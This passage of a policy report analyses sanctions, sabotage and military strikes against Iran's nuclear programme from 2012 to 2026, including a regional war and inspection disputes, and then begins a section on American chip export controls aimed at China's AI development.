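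The choice of targets fits well with retaliation for sanctions. Saudi Arabia had offered to replace Iranian oil on the world market, and American banking rules were cutting Iran off from international finance. A National Security Agency paper of April 2013, which Edward Snowden later leaked, said intercepted communications showed that the bank attacks were retaliation for Western action against the nuclear programme. It said Iran had learned from the April 2012 attack on its oil industry, but did not give a motive for the Aramco attack with the same confidence. There is therefore fairly strong evidence that Iran was retaliating against the pressure campaign as a whole, but weaker evidence that it was responding to Stuxnet in particular.

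### How sanctions led to the 2015 agreement

Early UN sanctions restricted nuclear and missile supplies and froze the assets of certain people and companies, but they did not stop Iran from adding centrifuges. From late 2011 the United States threatened foreign banks that handled Iranian oil payments with sanctions, and a European oil embargo followed. Iran's oil exports fell by more than half between 2011 and 2013, and its currency collapsed.

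Iran responded at first by expanding the programme. Its stock of low-enriched uranium grew from 839 kilograms in 2008 to 8,271 in 2013, according to Cato. Trita Parsi, who interviewed Iranian officials, wrote for Cato that Iran was deliberately showing the West that pressure would fail without concessions.

The United States also softened its position. It had insisted for years that Iran stop enriching uranium altogether, but in secret talks in Oman in early 2013, American officials indicated that Iran might keep a small enrichment programme under inspection. Hassan Rouhani won Iran's presidential election that June after promising to seek relief from sanctions. An interim agreement followed in November, and the full agreement, the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, in July 2015.

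Iran agreed to enrich uranium to no more than 3.67 per cent and to keep a stock of no more than 300 kilograms, both for 15 years. For ten years it would enrich with only 5,060 centrifuges. It also removed the core of an unfinished reactor that could have produced plutonium, and accepted much closer inspection. American officials estimated that Iran would need about a year to make enough material for one bomb, up from two or three months. In return the United States, the European Union and the United Nations lifted their nuclear sanctions. The agreement included a way to restore the UN sanctions, and European governments used it in 2025.

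Supporters of sanctions can argue that Rouhani's promise would have meant little if the economy had been healthy. But Cato argues that Iran had been willing to bargain much earlier. In 2003, when it had only 164 centrifuges operating, it offered through the Swiss embassy to accept stricter inspections if the United States ended its hostile policy. In 2010 it agreed with Turkey and Brazil to send much of its low-enriched uranium abroad.

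Neither offer proves that Washington missed an easy settlement. American officials doubted that Iran's leaders stood behind the first, and by the time of the second Iran had enriched so much more uranium that, even after the shipment, it would have had enough for a bomb if it enriched the remainder further. Sanctions gave Washington something valuable to offer, but the course of the talks suggests that they would not have been enough alone. Iran expanded its programme while Washington insisted on zero enrichment, and accepted limits once it could keep part of the programme and recover its oil trade.

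### The American withdrawal and the crisis of 2019–2020

President Donald Trump withdrew from the agreement in May 2018, although IAEA inspectors had repeatedly reported that Iran was complying. Trump objected that the main limits would expire and that the agreement ignored Iran's missiles and its support for armed groups. His administration restored the sanctions and issued twelve demands, including an end to all enrichment. This gave Iran a clear example of the problem that Cebul and colleagues described, in which a strong state wins a concession and then asks for more.

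For a year Iran stayed within the limits and waited for Europe to make up for the lost trade. In May 2019 the United States ended the exemptions that had let several countries keep buying Iranian oil. Iran then began to exceed the limits in announced steps, which it said it would reverse if it got economic relief. In December 2018 Rouhani had warned that if Iran could not export oil through the Persian Gulf, nobody would.

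Mines damaged four ships off the United Arab Emirates in May 2019 and two more tankers in the Gulf of Oman in June. The United States blamed Iran, which denied responsibility. The Washington Post traced the crisis to Iran's search for covert ways to respond to sanctions. The United States sent more forces to the region. On 20 June Iran shot down an American surveillance drone, which it said had entered its airspace. The United States said the drone had been over international waters.

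Trump approved air strikes on Iranian radars and missile batteries but called them off shortly before they were due. He said a general had estimated 150 deaths, which seemed out of proportion to the loss of a drone. The United States instead launched a cyberattack on a database that an Iranian paramilitary force used to choose targets (Sexton and Aspen, 2019, *US considers a second cyber attack on Iran*).

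This avoided a larger clash in June, but the attacks continued. On 14 September, drones and cruise missiles hit two Saudi oil facilities and briefly halved the kingdom's production. Ali and Stewart (2019) report in *U.S. Carried Out Secret Cyber Strike on Iran* that Washington again blamed Iran and again chose a secret cyberattack, this time on hardware Iran used to spread propaganda.

The two governments came closest to war over Iraq. In December 2019 a rocket attack killed an American contractor there. American aircraft then bombed the Iran-backed militia that Washington held responsible, killing about 25 of its members. The militia's supporters responded by storming the outer buildings of the American embassy in Baghdad. On 3 January 2020 an American drone killed Qassem Soleimani, the general who directed Iran's allied militias abroad. Both the sanctions and the older contest for influence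 in Iraq had contributed to the confrontation, and Washington did not present the killing as a way of stopping the nuclear programme. Two days later Iran announced that it would no longer observe any limit on its centrifuges, a step it had already been planning.

On 8 January Iran fired ballistic missiles at two Iraqi bases that housed American troops. It warned the Iraqi government shortly beforehand, and the Americans had already moved many people and aircraft. The missiles killed nobody, though more than 100 soldiers suffered brain injuries. Trump said Iran appeared to be standing down, and he ordered no further strikes. Iran had retaliated publicly without forcing Trump to respond, but escalation was only narrowly avoided. Kenneth McKenzie, the American commander in the region, later estimated that 100 to 150 Americans might have died if the larger base had not been partly evacuated.

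Hours after the missile attack, an Iranian air-defence crew near Tehran mistook a Ukrainian airliner for an incoming cruise missile and shot it down, killing all 176 people on board, most of them Iranians and Canadians. The crew was on alert for American retaliation, and the authorities had not closed the airspace. Iran denied responsibility for three days before admitting the error. Iranian air defences could have shot down an American military aircraft in a similar error, and Washington would have had little reason to believe it was a mistake.

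### Whether cyberattacks escalate

Trump's choice of a cyberattack in June 2019 fits a common research finding that cyberattacks provoke less retaliation than physical ones. Sarah Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider tested this on about 1,000 Americans in a survey experiment published that year. *Cyber and Cross-Domain Deterrence* (Schneider 2018) describes the nine scenarios they used, each involving an attack on an American power plant. The scenarios varied both the means of attack (cyber, conventional or nuclear) and the harm it caused (economic damage, deaths or nuclear fallout), so that the researchers could separate the effects of the two.

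Schneider reports in Good Authority's *Are cyber operations a U.S. retaliatory option* that respondents were less willing to support retaliation after a cyberattack than after an air strike, even when the two did similar damage. War games and statistical studies of real incidents had mostly produced similar results. Schneider adds that the features that make a cyberattack less provocative also make it a poor warning. The target may not notice it, may not know who did it, and may be able to fix the weakness that made it possible. Marks (2019) reports in *The Cybersecurity 202* that a separate study by Brandon Valeriano and Benjamin Jensen found that cyberattacks neither provoke nor deter further ones. The strikes on Saudi oil came three months after the June attack, so the attack at least did not deter Iran for long.

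In a newer experiment, however, 40.7 per cent of American military cadets chose to escalate after a cyberattack, compared with 5.0 per cent after an armed attack. In *Implausible Deniability and Escalation in the Gray Zone*, Sukin and Hedgecock (2026) asked 735 cadets how they would respond to an attack in Somalia that caused casualties among four American soldiers and eight civilians. The attack was either a cyberattack or an armed attack, and the attacker was Iran's army, a group sponsored by Iran or a group with no known sponsor.

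This gap partly reflects how the researchers counted escalation. A cadet who answered a cyberattack with physical force counted as escalating, while one who answered an armed attack with physical force counted as responding in kind, so a cyberattack left more room to escalate. But random choices would have produced only part of the gap. After a cyberattack by an Iranian-sponsored group, cadets escalated 54 per cent of the time, compared with 43 per cent if they had chosen at random. After an armed attack by the same group, they escalated 9 per cent of the time, compared with 29 per cent at random.

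The two experiments are compatible. People tend to answer a cyberattack more mildly than an armed attack, but often with something stronger than the cyberattack itself. About a third of the cadets wanted to answer a cyberattack with physical force. But the cadets were less likely to choose the most severe option, a physical attack on a state, after a cyberattack than after an armed attack.

These results are a poor guide to how a government would react to sabotage of a prized weapons or technology programme. The respondents were Americans imagining an attack on their own country or on its troops abroad, and the United States can absorb a blow from a weaker state. A government that believes its survival depends on a programme may react differently. Inkstick's *Ladder Theory Part II* describes another survey, by Marcelo Leal and Paul Musgrave, in which support for harsh retaliation rose steadily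 with the severity of a cyberattack, with no clear threshold. Stuxnet may have led to little escalation partly because it did little damage, and an operation that ended a nuclear or AI programme would have to do far more.

The Atlantic Council's *What do we know about cyber operations during militarized crises?* points out that no one has seen two nuclear powers use cyberattacks on each other during a military crisis. Healey and Jervis (2020) think that in the relatively calm decades after the Cold War, cyberattacks gave governments a way to act without killing anyone, but that in a crisis the same attacks could make matters worse. One danger is that the victim of an intrusion cannot easily tell spying from preparation for an attack. Acton (2020) warns in *Cyber Warfare & Inadvertent Escalation* that if the intrusion is in a network that controls nuclear weapons, the victim may fear losing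 its weapons and feel pressure to use them first.

The experiments also measure only retaliation. A government can instead respond to sabotage by speeding up its programme, and Iran did this more often than it retaliated.

### Sabotage and faster enrichment, 2020–2024

An explosion in July 2020 wrecked a building at Natanz where Iran assembled advanced centrifuges. In November attackers near Tehran shot dead Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, who had led the weapons work that Iran stopped in 2003. On 11 April 2021 a blackout hit the underground enrichment halls at Natanz. Zetter explains in *Sabotage at Iranian Nuclear Plant Was Likely Meant to Permanently Damage Centrifuges* that centrifuges have to slow down gradually, and that a sudden loss of both main and backup power can shake them to pieces. Iranian officials later acknowledged that the blackout had damaged machines. Iran blamed Israel for all three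 incidents.

Iran returned to 20 per cent enrichment in January 2021 and reached 60 per cent in April. Most of the work of enrichment goes into the early stages, so uranium at 20 per cent has already had about nine-tenths of the work needed to reach weapons grade, and uranium at 60 per cent has had nearly all of it. The table shows what happened shortly before each of Iran's main increases in enrichment.

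| Iran's step | What came before it | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| Nearly 20%, February 2010 | Talks on reactor fuel stalled | A few months |
| Above 3.67%, July 2019 | United States ended oil exemptions | Two months |
| 20% again, January 2021 | Killing of Fakhrizadeh | Five weeks |
| 60%, April 2021 | Blackout at Natanz | Less than a week |
| 60% at a second plant, November 2022 | IAEA's board censured Iran | Five days |

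The case that sabotage led Iran to step up enrichment is strongest for April 2021. Two days after the blackout, Iran announced that it would enrich uranium to 60 per cent, and Rouhani described the move as an answer to the sabotage. No civilian need explained the sudden change. But talks on reviving the 2015 agreement had opened in Vienna the week before, which also gave Iran a reason to strengthen its bargaining position. The blackout probably determined when Iran took this step, and perhaps how far it went, without being the only reason for it.

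Fakhrizadeh's death had a less direct effect. Four days later, parliament passed a law ordering enrichment to 20 per cent and reduced inspections unless sanctions were eased. Members had been working on the bill before the killing, and its main demand was for sanctions relief. Rouhani's government opposed it, saying it would harm diplomacy. The killing seems to have weakened those who wanted to wait for Joe Biden, the incoming American president, and sped up a measure that hardliners already wanted.

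Sabotage did not always lead Iran to enrich uranium to a higher level. After the explosion of July 2020, Iran kept enriching to about 4.5 per cent but began work on a replacement building inside a nearby mountain. In June 2021 an attack on a workshop at Karaj that made centrifuge parts damaged the IAEA's cameras, and Iran kept the agency from replacing them for months. The table also shows that Iran raised enrichment after sanctions and diplomatic censure. Iran used enrichment to respond to pressure of any kind. It could adjust this response and, until it had learned too much from the work, largely reverse it.

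The campaign may still have slowed Iran down. Nobody knows how many centrifuges Iran would have had without the explosions, or whether it would have enriched uranium to 60 per cent anyway. But the 2015 agreement had measurable results that the sabotage did not. While Iran observed the agreement, it had less than 300 kilograms of low-enriched uranium and would have needed at least about a year to make enough material for a bomb. By October 2024 it had about 182 kilograms enriched to 60 per cent. The IAEA estimates that about 42 kilograms at that level is enough for one bomb if enriched further, so Iran had enough for four. American officials thought it could produce the material for the first bomb within a week or two, though building a working weapon would take longer.

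In 2024 Israel and Iran openly attacked each other's territory for the first time. The immediate causes were the war in Gaza and an Israeli air strike on Iran's diplomatic compound in Damascus, rather than the nuclear programme. Iran fired hundreds of drones and missiles at Israel in April and about 180 ballistic missiles in October. Israel's reply on 26 October destroyed most of Iran's remaining long-range air-defence systems, leaving its nuclear plants more exposed.

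## Strikes on Iran and the regional war, 2025–2026

In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear plants, after years of sanctions, sabotage and assassinations had failed to stop its nuclear programme. The fighting lasted twelve days, and Iran answered the American strikes with one missile attack, which it announced in advance. On 28 February 2026 Israel and the United States attacked again and killed Iran's supreme leader. This time Iran fired on its Arab neighbours and closed the Strait of Hormuz, the outlet for about a fifth of the world's oil. The war was still going on in December 2026.

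### The twelve-day war of June 2025

Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025, opened talks with Iran in April and gave it 60 days to accept a deal. The talks stalled over whether Iran could enrich uranium at all, which had also blocked agreement before 2013. On 12 June the IAEA's board found, by 19 votes to 3, that Iran was breaking its agreement with the agency, mainly because it had not explained traces of uranium at undeclared sites. The board had last made such a finding in 2005. Iran responded by declaring a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit it on 13 June, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026), but Israel began bombing that morning.

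Israel had prepared the attack for months, so the vote did not cause it. Iranian officials nevertheless accused the agency of providing a pretext. Israel called the operation pre-emptive, but it was preventive as this report uses the term, because Israel's main argument concerned a bomb that Iran might build later. American intelligence agencies had judged in March that Iran was not building one.

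The first strikes killed the chief of Iran's armed forces, the commander of the Revolutionary Guards and several nuclear scientists. Israel also wrecked the above-ground enrichment plant at Natanz, but it had no bomb that could reach Fordow, a plant inside a mountain near Qom. On 22 June American B-2 bombers dropped 14 bombs of about 13.6 tonnes each on Fordow and Natanz, and a submarine fired cruise missiles at Isfahan. The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, said the mission "was not and has not been about regime change".

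Iran retaliated much more heavily against Israel than against the United States. It fired more than 500 ballistic missiles at Israel over the twelve days, killing about 30 people. It fired 14 missiles at American forces at Al Udeid air base in Qatar, one for each bomb the United States had dropped. Iran gave notice before that strike, and nobody died. Trump called it "a very weak response, which we expected", and thanked Iran for the warning. A ceasefire took hold on 24 June. Iran's government put the Iranian death toll at more than 1,000.

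Iran's attack on Al Udeid closely resembled its response to the killing of Soleimani in 2020. Both times it retaliated publicly, did little harm and let Washington stop. It could do this in 2025 partly because the Americans had said their aims were limited and that they had achieved them.

### Damage and missing uranium

Trump said the strikes had "obliterated" Iran's nuclear sites. In an early assessment leaked within days, the Pentagon's intelligence agency estimated that they had delayed the nuclear programme by only a few months. The CIA's director said the main facilities would take years to rebuild, and on 2 July the Pentagon estimated that the programme had been set back one to two years. Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, thought Iran could be enriching some uranium again within months.

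These estimates partly measured different things. Replacing the lost plants would take years, but making one bomb's worth of material from the uranium Iran already had would need only a small plant. The IAEA estimated that just before the war Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, more than twice as much as in October 2024. Grossi has said this could be enough for as many as ten bombs.

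A rough calculation suggests that such a plant could be small. Turning 42 kilograms of this uranium into about 25 kilograms at 90 per cent takes roughly 60 separative work units, the standard measure of enrichment effort. A single group of 174 of Iran's IR-6 centrifuges, at about five units per machine per year, would do this in less than a month. It is unknown whether Iran has enough working centrifuges outside the bombed plants. Inspectors had been unable to track its centrifuge production since 2021.

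Nobody outside Iran knows exactly where its enriched uranium is. Observers think much of it is probably in tunnels at Isfahan, as Cook (2026) reports in *Images show mystery site near Pickaxe Mountain as Trump makes Iran threat*. Iran may have moved some before the bombing. The attackers damaged the plants that inspectors had visited regularly, and then lost track of the material made there.

Iran ended inspectors' access in early July, when its government put into force a law suspending cooperation with the IAEA, and the agency withdrew its remaining inspectors. Some later returned to undamaged sites, but Iran kept them out of the bombed ones. On 9 September Grossi and Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, agreed in Cairo on steps towards resuming inspections, but Iran warned that it would abandon the agreement if the UN sanctions came back.

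### From the ceasefire to a new war

Britain, France and Germany had started the process of restoring those sanctions on 28 August. The 2015 agreement let any of them do this without the risk of a Russian or Chinese veto, but only until 18 October. They offered to wait if Iran gave inspectors access, accounted for the uranium and resumed talks with Washington. The Cairo agreement did not satisfy them, and the sanctions returned on the night of 27 September, restricting Iran's trade in arms and in nuclear and missile technology and freezing some of its assets abroad. In November the IAEA's board demanded prompt information about the uranium, and Iran formally ended the Cairo agreement.

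The European governments followed the deterrence model. They expected a firm deadline to produce concessions, and feared that letting it pass would reward Iran for hiding its uranium. Iran responded as the spiral model predicts, by cooperating less. But it had already refused access for months before the sanctions returned, so patience might not have worked either.

The sanctions also weakened Iran's currency, which collapsed in December 2025. Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, called the collapse the "grand culmination" of the administration's economic pressure. It helped set off protests over prices, which grew into a movement against the government. In January 2026 security forces killed thousands of people, giving the United States a reason to attack that had little to do with Iran's nuclear programme.

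The United States then assembled its largest force in the region since the 2003 invasion of Iraq, while its envoys negotiated with Iran through February. Trump told Congress that month that Iran had restarted its nuclear programme and was developing missiles that could reach America. The first claim was hard to reconcile with his earlier statement that the programme had been obliterated, and American intelligence had estimated that Iran would need until 2035 to develop such missiles. Iran told the IAEA that threats and attacks had made normal inspections impossible.

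The commitment problem can explain part of the timing, even though Iran had been getting weaker. Israel had destroyed much of Iran's air defence, and Iran's ally Hezbollah had suffered heavy losses in Lebanon. But Iran could rebuild, so an attack would look less risky in early 2026 than a few years later. Iran's mild response in June 2025 may have added to this impression. The Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, urged Trump to strike Iran's leaders, and reports described intelligence he supplied as decisive.

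On 27 February, while the talks were still under way, Trump gave the order to strike. Israel had also attacked during negotiations in June 2025, two days before the next round. The two attacks gave Iran reason to fear that any American offer was a cover for a surprise attack, as Mao had wrongly feared of Soviet talks in 1969.

### How the war spread

American and Israeli forces carried out hundreds of strikes on the first day and killed Ali Khamenei, Iran's supreme leader since 1989, and other senior officials. Within hours Iran launched missiles and drones at Israel and at American bases in the region. It also hit airports, cities and energy plants in the Gulf states that hosted American forces. Kuwait, Bahrain, Qatar, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates came under attack in the first few days, as did parts of Iraq and Jordan.

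Shipping through the Strait of Hormuz almost stopped on 1 March, with about 150 ships waiting. An adviser to the Revolutionary Guards threatened to set fire to any vessel that tried to pass. Iran could not match American air power, so it used its position beside the strait to make the war expensive for everyone who bought oil. Hassan Rouhani had threatened something similar in 2018.

The war spread through alliances and through Iran's attacks on its neighbours. Hezbollah began firing at Israel in early March, and Israel invaded southern Lebanon. Iran's allies in Iraq attacked American bases, and the Houthis, the Iran-backed movement that controls much of Yemen, fired at Israel from 28 March. Saudi Arabia, the UAE, Kuwait and Bahrain all eventually struck back at Iran. Iran's attacks at first made these neighbours more supportive of the war, though Iran may have hoped they would press Washington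 to stop. By the end of March, the four were reportedly urging Trump to continue until Iran's leadership changed.

Both sides also retaliated against similar targets. On 18 March Israel bombed the South Pars gas field, and Iran attacked Qatar's main gas plant, the largest of its kind in the world. On 21 March the United States dropped bunker-busting bombs on Natanz. Iran then fired missiles at Dimona, the town near Israel's nuclear research centre, injuring at least 78 people. Iran said it was aiming at the centre. Like Iraq's attempt on Dimona in 1991, the attack missed the centre and brought no nuclear response.

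Killing Iran's leaders made its behaviour harder to control. Iran had prepared for such an attack by allowing separate units to fight on their own. On 7 March President Masoud Pezeshkian apologised to neighbouring countries, blamed poor communication in the ranks and promised that Iran would strike them only if the Americans attacked from their territory. The attacks continued, and it is unclear whether commanders had not received new orders or had ignored him. Either way, an attacker that wanted to negotiate limits could not be sure that anyone in Iran could enforce them. On 8 March Iran named Khamenei's son Mojtaba as his successor.

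On 2 March a Kuwaiti pilot shot down three American fighters by mistake. This did not widen the war, because Kuwait and the United States were on the same side and could explain it to each other. Missiles also entered Turkish airspace four times that month, and NATO forces intercepted them. Iran denied firing at Turkey, and Turkey stayed out of the war.

### Ceasefires and blockades

On 7 April Trump threatened that "a whole civilization will die tonight". Later that day he announced a two-week ceasefire, mediated by Pakistan, and Iran agreed to reopen the strait. Coercion seemed to have secured this concession, but the parties disagreed about whether the deal, which started from a ten-point proposal, covered Lebanon. Israel bombed Lebanon heavily on 8 April, killing at least 357 people, and Iran stopped traffic through the strait again.

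American and Iranian negotiators met in Islamabad on 11 April and talked for 21 hours without agreement. Two days later the American navy began to blockade Iran's ports. During the blockade, Iran kept most ships from using the strait. The table lists the main attempts to end the fighting.

| Date, 2026 | Agreement | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| 7 April | Two-week ceasefire, strait to reopen | Israeli strikes on Lebanon, strait closed again |
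| 21 April | Ceasefire extended without a time limit | Both blockades continued, clashes in June |
| 17 June | Memorandum to end the war and lift both blockades | Clashes, then a renewed ceasefire on 28 June |
| 28 June | Ceasefire resumed | Iran attacked three merchant ships, and fighting restarted on 8 July |

Clashes during the truces followed the pattern of a threat spiral. In early June American forces struck Iranian territory and Iran attacked Kuwait. Trump suggested on 3 June that Iran was "provoked", according to CNN's *Trump suggests Iran was "provoked" into attacking Gulf Arab neighbors* (2026). A few days later an Iranian drone brought down an American helicopter near the strait. Iran said it had not aimed at the helicopter, but the United States responded with more strikes.

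The June memorandum came closest to dealing with the original dispute. Iran said the draft committed it not to make or acquire nuclear weapons, and allowed it to dilute its highly enriched uranium at home instead of sending it abroad. The two sides gave themselves 60 days to negotiate further. They had agreed to lift their blockades first, but each could restore its own within days, which made the deal easy to accept but gave neither side much protection if the other broke it.

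On 8 July, after the attacks on merchant ships, the United States struck about 80 targets in Iran and soon restored its blockade. Iran said it had carried out 85 attacks of its own, and one of them killed three American soldiers in Jordan. The fighting slowed in August and picked up again in September. The war also revived the civil war in Yemen, where the Houthis began an offensive in September. In October they launched drones and missiles at Saudi Arabia.

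Trump promised in October not to resume major strikes before the 3 November elections. His party then lost control of Congress, partly because of the war and fuel prices. The United States continued small strikes on an Iranian island in the strait, and Iran continued its drone attacks on Bahrain and Kuwait. On 7 November the Revolutionary Guards said they would no longer limit their missiles to a range of 2,000 kilometres.

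CBS News' *Iran doubles down on demands to end war* reports that on 4 December Iran's top security official said the country's seven conditions for reopening the strait were not negotiable. They included an end to the blockade and payment for war damage. By then American forces had turned back or redirected at least 163 ships, and in one week had destroyed two Iranian sea drones that they said were laying mines. Trump argued that the blockade was working well enough without a deal or new strikes. He also said it would "make sense" for Israel to resume bombing once it had formed a new government.

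The war has killed thousands of people. UNICEF, the UN children's agency, counted 300 children among the dead by 12 March, less than two weeks after the war began. By November the Pentagon put American military spending on the war at $48.3 billion. In mid-November commercial traffic through the Strait of Hormuz was still about 65 per cent below its pre-war level. The American navy says it has guided more than 4,000 ships out of the Gulf with 2 billion barrels of oil, an amount that would have passed through the strait in about 100 days before the war.

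### What the attackers expected

The Wall Street Journal reported in August that Tulsi Gabbard, then the director of national intelligence, had warned Trump before the war that Iran could close the Strait of Hormuz and attack American forces, and that killing Khamenei could bring a more radical government to power. The Jerusalem Post's *Gabbard warned Donald Trump an Iran attack could close Hormuz* and Ynet's *Trump was warned an Iran war could spiral* (2026) also describe these warnings, and Ynet adds that officials thought the Iranian system could survive an attempt to overthrow it.

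These reports appeared after six months of war, when officials had good reason to show they had been right. What people said and did at the time is better evidence. Qatar and other Gulf states predicted before the attack that escalation would badly harm the region. On 10 March Dan Caine, the most senior American general, acknowledged that Iran was fighting back but said it was fighting no harder than the United States had expected. The attackers clearly expected missiles and drones.

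The Trump administration seems to have been less prepared for a long closure of the Strait of Hormuz. On 9 March Trump said that the war was "very complete, pretty much". Four days later his government eased restrictions on Russian oil to bring down prices. On 16 March he asked China and NATO countries to help reopen the strait, and they refused. American forces began an air campaign to reopen it only on 19 March, almost three weeks after ships had stopped. If the administration had expected a long closure, it would probably have arranged some of these measures beforehand.

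American leaders also overestimated how quickly they had worn Iran down. One analyst calculated that Iran's daily missile launches had fallen from 480 to 40 in under two weeks, and its drone launches from 720 to 60. On 26 March Trump and Hegseth said that they had neutralised Iran's military. The next day Iranian missiles and drones hit an air base in Saudi Arabia, wounding at least 15 American soldiers and damaging several aircraft. A leaked American intelligence report later concluded that Iran still had about 70 per cent of its missiles and launchers when the April ceasefire began. Launches had probably fallen because Iran was saving weapons as well as losing them.

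Iranians also did not overthrow their government, although Trump and Netanyahu had called on them to do so on the first day. In the third week, analysts found few signs that Iranian soldiers were deserting, and on 19 March Netanyahu said, "You can't make a revolution from the air."

Little of this was inadvertent escalation as *Dangerous Thresholds* defines it. Killing a head of state crosses an obvious threshold, and Iran knew that closing the strait would be a major escalation. The attackers misjudged how long Iran could keep fighting and how much harm it could do, which is closer to Germany's mistake about submarine warfare in 1917 than to the American failure to understand China in 1950.

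### Nuclear aims and other aims

The 2026 war is an imperfect test of what happens when a state attacks a rival's nuclear programme, because the attackers wanted much more than to stop the programme. On 28 February Trump said the purpose was regime change. He cited Iran's support for armed groups, its killing of protesters and its past attacks on Americans, as well as the danger of a nuclear Iran. Israel's defence minister, Israel Katz, called the strikes a "pre-emptive attack" to remove threats to Israel. In late March Trump said he would prefer to take Iran's oil. Later American goals included reopening the Strait of Hormuz, which had been open until the war.

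By 28 March American forces had struck more than 11,000 targets. The two attackers bombed only a few known nuclear sites, including Natanz, a heavy-water plant at Arak and a uranium ore processing plant in Yazd province. Most of the effort went into striking missile and drone sites, air defences, the navy and the headquarters of the Revolutionary Guards.

Comparing the two American attacks suggests that these wider aims mattered a great deal. In June 2025 the United States hit three nuclear sites and said it was not seeking regime change, and Iran responded by firing 14 missiles at one base. Eight months later the United States joined in killing Iran's leader and called for a revolution, and Iran attacked half a dozen neighbours and the world's oil supply. A government that expects to fall has little reason to hold back, because complying will not save it. American policy in 2003 similarly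 gave Saddam Hussein no assurance that he would survive if he complied.

The comparison is imperfect. By 2026 Iran had already been attacked once, and may have concluded that its restraint had invited another attack. Its leaders had also just faced an uprising. Even in 2025, Iran showed no restraint towards Israel, which had killed its commanders and bombed Tehran.

The nuclear dispute was also a cause of the regional war, not just an excuse for it. The June strikes left the uranium unaccounted for, which gave Europe a reason to restore sanctions and gave Washington and Israel a reason to keep threatening force. The sanctions then worsened the economic crisis behind the protests. The 2025 strikes did not lead directly to a regional war, but they made the dispute harder to settle. Without the uprising and the wish to overthrow the government, the next round of fighting might have been more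 like the first.

### Iran's programme after the strikes

The attacks destroyed or badly damaged all three Iranian enrichment plants known to be running in June 2025, according to *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026). Iran's stock of uranium enriched to 60 per cent had been growing by more than 30 kilograms a month since October 2024, enough for a bomb every five or six weeks. Had that continued, Iran would by now have material for about a dozen more bombs. Netanyahu said on 1 April that the strikes had eliminated Iran's ability to produce nuclear weapons and ballistic missiles.

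The attacks also showed how exposed Iran was. It could not protect its leaders, and by the end of March the United States was flying B-52s, a type of large bomber that first flew in 1952, over the country. Many people had predicted that bombing enrichment plants would lead Iran to rush to build a nuclear weapon, and supporters of force can add that this has not visibly happened.

Netanyahu's claim about nuclear weapons goes too far, because in November 2026 the IAEA could still not confirm the location or condition of the uranium. Under the agency's guidelines, inspectors should check such material every month, but they had not done so for 17 months. At a board meeting on 19 November, the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling". Grossi reported that inspectors had visited only the undamaged Bushehr power plant in the previous quarter.

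The IAEA is increasingly worried about the enrichment plant that Iran declared the day before the 2025 war. Diplomats believe the plant is in the tunnels at Isfahan, but Reuters reports that the IAEA does not know its exact location or whether it contains nuclear material. It may be an empty hall, but if it has working centrifuges and is near the stored uranium, it could be the small plant that Iran would need to make material for a bomb.

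Iran has linked inspectors' access to its own safety. The IAEA's November report quotes Iran's complaint about "persistent, explicit, and public threats" by the American president, according to the Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026). Iran says it will allow inspections to resume when conditions permit. In *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026), the Iranian state broadcaster Press TV reports that Iran's envoy to the agency, Reza Najafi, argued that blaming Iran for the loss of monitoring reverses cause and effect.

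Najafi leaves out that Iran passed the law suspending cooperation and had obstructed inspectors for years before the first strikes, but the problem he describes is real. To satisfy the agency, Iran would have to show where its uranium is, which would also show Israel and the United States what to bomb. Iran has also complained about an American reward of up to $20 million for information on its nuclear programme, and has pressed the agency to keep what it learns confidential. An inspection agreement would therefore need a credible promise that nobody will attack the sites Iran reveals.

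It is harder to tell whether the war has made Iran's leaders more determined to have a bomb. They have stronger reasons to want one, since two nuclear-armed states have attacked them twice, and Khamenei, who had issued a religious ruling against nuclear weapons, is dead. But the IAEA had found no evidence by February 2026 that Iran was building a weapon, and in June Iran was prepared to dilute its uranium as part of a deal. It may be keeping the uranium mainly to bargain with. In late October it rejected a Qatari peace plan and said its nuclear policy would not change, which fits either explanation.

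Iran can make its own nuclear fuel, so under Braut-Hegghammer's hypothesis it should recover quickly, but it has shown no public sign of doing so. Repeated bombing and the threat of more may have prevented a recovery, or Iran may be rebuilding in secret. Unlike after the raid on Osirak, outsiders already suspected a secret programme after the attacks of 2025 and 2026, but they had few ways to check.

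Underground construction has added to the suspicion. The Institute for Science and International Security, David Albright's research group, announced in November 2026 that it had identified a new site at Behjatabad, 62 kilometres from both Isfahan and Natanz. Cook reports that visible work began in December 2025, after the first war and before the second. By 24 November 2026, satellite images showed at least four tunnel entrances, a perimeter wall and several checkpoints. The institute says it cannot rule out a nuclear purpose. Sam Lair of the Foreign Policy Research Institute thinks the site could be a missile base because it resembles others in Iran, but says it is too early to know.

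Iran has also been strengthening the tunnels at Pickaxe Mountain, a site near Natanz that it started building after the 2020 explosion at Natanz. The tunnels lie up to 100 metres deep under granite, and analysts doubt that even the largest American conventional bomb could destroy them. Iran says it is doing no nuclear work there but has not let the IAEA in. On 26 November Trump said the United States had seen no "real activity" at the mountain recently, and would "definitely" bomb the site if it attacked Iran again.

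## American chip controls and China's countermeasures, 2022–2026

The main attempt so far to slow a rival's AI programme has stayed economic, unlike the campaign against Iran's nuclear programme, which moved from sanctions to bombing. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted China's supply of advanced chips, and China has responded with controls on minerals that American factories need. In October 2025 the two governments threatened to cut off supplies to much of each other's high-technology industry, but they agreed a truce within three weeks. The truce was still holding in early December 2026, though the United States had just tightened its chip rules again.

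### What the controls cover

Large AI models need thousands of specialised chips working together. The American company Nvidia designs most of the best ones, and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures them. On 7 October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which writes export rules for the US Commerce Department, began to require a licence to sell such chips to China and said it would normally refuse to grant one. The rule applied to chips above set limits on computing performance and on how fast they exchange data with other chips.

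BIS also restricted sales of machines that Chinese factories could use to make advanced chips, and barred Americans from working for those factories without permission. Under the foreign direct product rule, restricted chips made abroad for Chinese customers also need an American licence if they are made with American technology or equipment. Nearly every advanced chip plant uses such equipment, so TSMC needs a licence to make these chips for a Chinese customer. Japan and the Netherlands, which make other essential chip-making machines, added their own controls in 2023.

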